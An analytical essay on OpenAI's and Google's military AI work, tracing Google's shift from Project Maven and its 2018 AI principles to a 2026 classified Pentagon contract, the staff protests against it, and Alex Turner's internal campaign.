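OpenAI's case for becoming a large business starts from the claim in its Charter that a company has to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AI turns out. Staying there costs far more than the $1 billion that donors pledged in 2015. Commercial success also benefits the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that holds a stake in the company. A 26 percent stake at the May 2026 valuation of $852 billion would be worth more than $200 billion on paper, making the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world.

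OpenAI justifies defence work by arguing that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves and to learn how to govern it, and that elected governments, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how the state uses force. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of OpenAI's military work, also objects to companies making decisions in war that belong to states. But OpenAI concedes in its principles that government use of AI can concentrate power, which it promises in its Charter to avoid. Deferring to governments offers weak protection against that danger when the government is gaining the power.

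Ebrahim reads the restructuring as a sign that profit now ranks above safety. OpenAI's spending commitments give this reading some support. At the time of the restructuring, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). A company with bills that large needs large customers. OpenAI's defenders can fairly reply that the same spending keeps it at the frontier, and that with less money it would have fallen behind companies with no such mission. Neither side can show what would have happened otherwise.

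### What "all of humanity" can exclude

In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, the legal scholar Latsonas (2026) compares OpenAI to a friend who lectures everyone about veganism for the sake of humanity, then orders a steak one evening and explains that saving humanity does not require a vegan diet. The friend has kept the goal but changed their mind about how to reach it. OpenAI's mission allowed the same kind of change. The Charter's sentence about AGI stayed the same when OpenAI banned military use, when it deleted the ban and when it signed the classified agreement. Because the mission was compatible with both banning and allowing military use, it cannot have determined which one OpenAI chose.

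OpenAI's mission to "benefit all of humanity" rules out selling to a military only if one also believes that arming that military does more harm than good. Reasonable people disagree about that, and the company decides which view to act on. The mission also concerns humanity as a whole. Someone who supports an airstrike can argue that it saves more lives than it takes, so the mission gives no special protection to the people it kills. A rule against harming others, like the one in the usage policy, at least protects each person individually.

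Even a broad purpose rules out some uses. Nobody could defend helping with genocide as a benefit to humanity, and OpenAI's principles forbid it. The purpose can also limit the reasons directors may give for their decisions, as when the attorneys general barred them from considering shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety. OpenAI's founders also had good reason to be vague, because in 2015 nobody knew what AI would be able to do, and a narrow mission might have been obsolete by 2019.

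But a vague purpose needs narrower rules, and it matters where a company puts them. Anthropic's purpose is also broad, but its contracts contained two specific bans, which the Pentagon wanted removed. OpenAI could have written its red lines into the article of its certificate of incorporation that states its mission. Any change would then need the nonprofit's approval and 21 days' notice to California's attorney general. Instead, OpenAI put them in a policy it can rewrite alone and a contract the public cannot read in full.

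## Google from Project Maven to the 2026 classified contract

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to rule out military use of their technology by writing a condition into the sale of their company. Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, according to the magazine account *DeepMind and Google*. Alex Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that under the agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, has described a narrower ban, on weapons, along with an independent committee to oversee AGI, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026). The difference matters because armies use a lot of software that is not a weapon. The companies have not published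 the agreement.

After the sale, the people with the most reason to enforce the condition worked for Google. Hassabis later tried to get DeepMind a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted "trustless" safeguards, which would work without anyone's goodwill. He then decided to build trust inside Google and keep a say in its decisions, so the ban came to depend largely on his influence.

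### Project Maven

Under a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google supplied software that helped analyse video from military drones. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Pichai to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. The petition gathered more than 4,000 signatures, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. In early June, Google executives said they would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

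Google's staff kept their employer out of Project Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with Palantir. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, Maven has since grown into a $13 billion programme. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the military has used it to choose targets in the Iran conflict, with support from Anthropic's Claude.

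### The uses Google ruled out

On 7 June 2018, days after the decision on Maven, Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The same year, DeepMind and several senior researchers, including Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

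The principles were worded loosely enough that they might not have excluded Maven, since the principal purpose of a program that picks out vehicles in drone video is analysis. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, noted in the university's *Google CEO* (2018) that Google had acknowledged that others might repurpose its AI, and she asked what responsibility a developer has after releasing a product.

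Even so, the principles had some effect. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that they led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. But Google still took on military computing work, winning the Nimbus contract with Israel in 2021 and a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022.

### February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles and removed the list of excluded uses. Google's *Responsible AI* gives several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and governments and bodies such as the G7 had published common frameworks for it. There was also a global competition for leadership in AI. Google thought democracies should win it, and that companies and governments should work together to build AI that "supports national security".

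The geopolitical argument justifies working with governments on security, which the 2018 principles already allowed, but it does not explain why Google no longer wanted to rule out weapons. The argument about general-purpose technology is better. A model like Gemini has no principal purpose, so a ban defined by principal purpose would hardly have applied to it. But Google could have fixed that by banning particular uses, as Anthropic did in its contracts.

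Google's staff now ask whether each project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks and whether the work needs custom research or only widely available technology. They must also follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted the new promise of "appropriate human oversight". Hassabis, who had co-written the announcement, later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". That was true of the weighing of benefits and risks, which Google had also promised in 2018, but Google had removed its bans on weapons and surveillance, and it needed nobody's consent to do so.

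### What the Pentagon got

Gemini was already running on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, including the GenAI.mil platform, when Google amended its contract on 27 April 2026 to cover classified networks. The parties signed at 4 p.m., according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

Google's spokespeople have confirmed only that it extended an existing contract and that the Pentagon would get API access, which lets military software send requests to Google's models. On 1 May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named Google among eight companies whose AI the department would deploy for "lawful operational use". The more detailed terms come from The Information, a technology news site, which cited one anonymous source. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that a source confirmed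 the "all lawful use" standard.

The contract reportedly allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", a scope that Anthropic had refused two months earlier.

The contract reportedly also mentions two sensitive uses: mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". It describes the system as "not intended for" either one and adds that it "should not be used for" them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that this wording makes such use unwelcome but not a breach. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person between the choice of a target and the order to fire. Google's spokespeople have said that the company remains committed to the view that AI should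 not be used in these ways without such oversight. This is a statement of opinion, and it also leaves open what counts as appropriate oversight.

Google also reportedly has no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Microsoft could disable services when it thought the Israeli military had broken its terms, but Google would have trouble showing that any lawful use of Gemini broke this contract. OpenAI says it could end its own agreement, but it is unclear whether Google could do the same.

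Finally, Google reportedly must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Bullock takes this to mean that Google has to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use officials want. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept full control of its safety software. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might weaken its assurances.

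Google probably cannot see how the military uses the models either. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reports that the classified networks are not connected to the public internet. Managers had reassured staff that the Pentagon was getting only API access, which usually means that requests pass through the supplier's computers. Turner guesses that Google instead installs servers inside the military's network, which would send nothing back to Google.

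Congress has not been able to check the terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 6 July that the Pentagon had given no details of the eight contracts beyond the standard of lawful operational use, and asked for their full text. In September The Intercept, which had filed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, was still waiting for the government to release Google's classified agreement.

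If Hassabis described the 2014 condition correctly, the contract breaks it, because Google DeepMind builds Gemini. Of the people who sold DeepMind, Hassabis is the best placed to object, but he has defended the work, arguing that Google needs to cooperate with governments for democratic values to prevail.

### Two staff protests

On the day Google signed the contract, about 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse. A third of them stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. They argued mainly that Google could not know how its AI was used on classified systems, so it could avoid contributing to harm only by refusing all such work. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, compared this protest with the one over Maven and interviewed people involved in each.

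| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 4,000 | About 600 at first, about 1,000 a week later |
| Demand | Stop work on one contract | Refuse all classified work |
| Resignations | Dozens within about two months | A few in public, spread over six months |
| Labour market | Staff in demand and well treated | Layoffs, and managers who hope AI can replace engineers |
| Ways to organise | Internal mailing lists and social network | Google had shut many of these down |
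| Outcome | Google let the contract lapse and published limits | Google signed the same day and kept the contract |

Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, attributes the weaker protest to layoffs and Google's curbs on internal communication. A current DeepMind researcher said many staff had not heard about the contract because the company never clearly told them. Both explanations are plausible, and the second might also account for the smaller number of signatures.

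Timing and the consequences of refusing probably mattered more. In 2018, staff had months to campaign against work already under way, and the contract was due to expire. In 2026, their letter arrived on the day of signing. Giving up Maven cost Google a few million dollars and brought no official punishment. By the 2026 signing, however, the Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to broad use, so Google could tell its staff it was only matching its competitors.

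The labour market is only part of the explanation, because leading AI researchers were still hard to replace. Competitors hired several from Google in 2026, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Such researchers could have put pressure on Google that ordinary engineers could not, but few seem to have tried.

Some staff have left, but Google has kept the contract. According to TechRadar's *Google management has lost its moral compass*, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, called his resignation "unavoidable" in a letter to colleagues. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. She resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.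 She wrote in her farewell letter that AI could help decarbonise grids in a "fantasy world" but not in this one.

### Alex Turner's campaign

Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, had expected petitions to fail. He reasoned that Google could absorb the loss of a hundred engineers but not of a few stars, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. Within a day or two, about 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean for help. In March, Dean, Turner and other Google staff signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

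This pressure seems to have had some effect on the Pentagon. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report from 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered the 2018 revolt, and the brief made them worry that the company might back out again. These concerns did not prevent a deal.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for what Google should accept instead. It would have ruled out untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body chosen by the chief scientist would have advised on contracts. Pichai could have overruled the body, but a yearly report to all AI employees would have disclosed when he did, and Google could not have dissolved it without advance notice. Turner wanted to stop anyone from quietly weakening the body, as Google had done with its principles.

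Turner asked Dean over lunch to head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Junior staff looked at it, but the two senior staff had not answered him when Google signed the contract. Senior managers had spent March assuring him that Google would never accept such a deal. Turner learned of the signing late at night from a group chat, and left Google on 9 June without another job.

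Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, though he thinks Google could then have walked away. He believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, and guesses from the weak terms that Dean made no such threat. But Pichai might have signed despite a threat, so the terms don't show whether Dean made one. Dean had left Google by early August, but Turner notes that no public information links his departure to the contract.

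Turner's criticism of Hassabis's reliance on personal influence is stronger. Hassabis had influence throughout, yet the reported contract contains no binding limit on weapons or surveillance. A safeguard that depends on one person's influence also weakens when that person changes jobs. In August Hassabis gave up his post as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Turner acknowledges that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse that outsiders would not have seen.

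### The drone-swarm contest

One such decision that did become public was Google's withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon prize competition for technology that would let a commander direct a swarm of autonomous drones by voice. Google's proposal was among the successful submissions, but the company told the government on 11 February 2026 that it would not continue. Records show that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson also said it wanted to concentrate on projects "where our models are most effective", as quoted in BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

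Both explanations may be true, and the records do not show that ethics decided the matter. If ethics did decide it, Google's reviewers could still turn down a weapons project a year after the company had deleted its ban, which would be evidence that the 2018 principles still had some effect. Other companies went ahead, and even Anthropic had submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The proposal may not have conflicted with Anthropic's ban on autonomous killing, since a person would have given the commands.

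Leaving the contest was also fairly easy, since it was optional and Google withdrew two weeks before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. By citing resources, the company avoided a public argument with the Pentagon, but it gave its staff no precedent to point to in April.

The contest had a stated military purpose, which reviewers could judge before Google built anything. Under the classified agreement, reviewers have much less to judge, because officials can use Gemini for a new purpose without submitting a proposal or telling Google.
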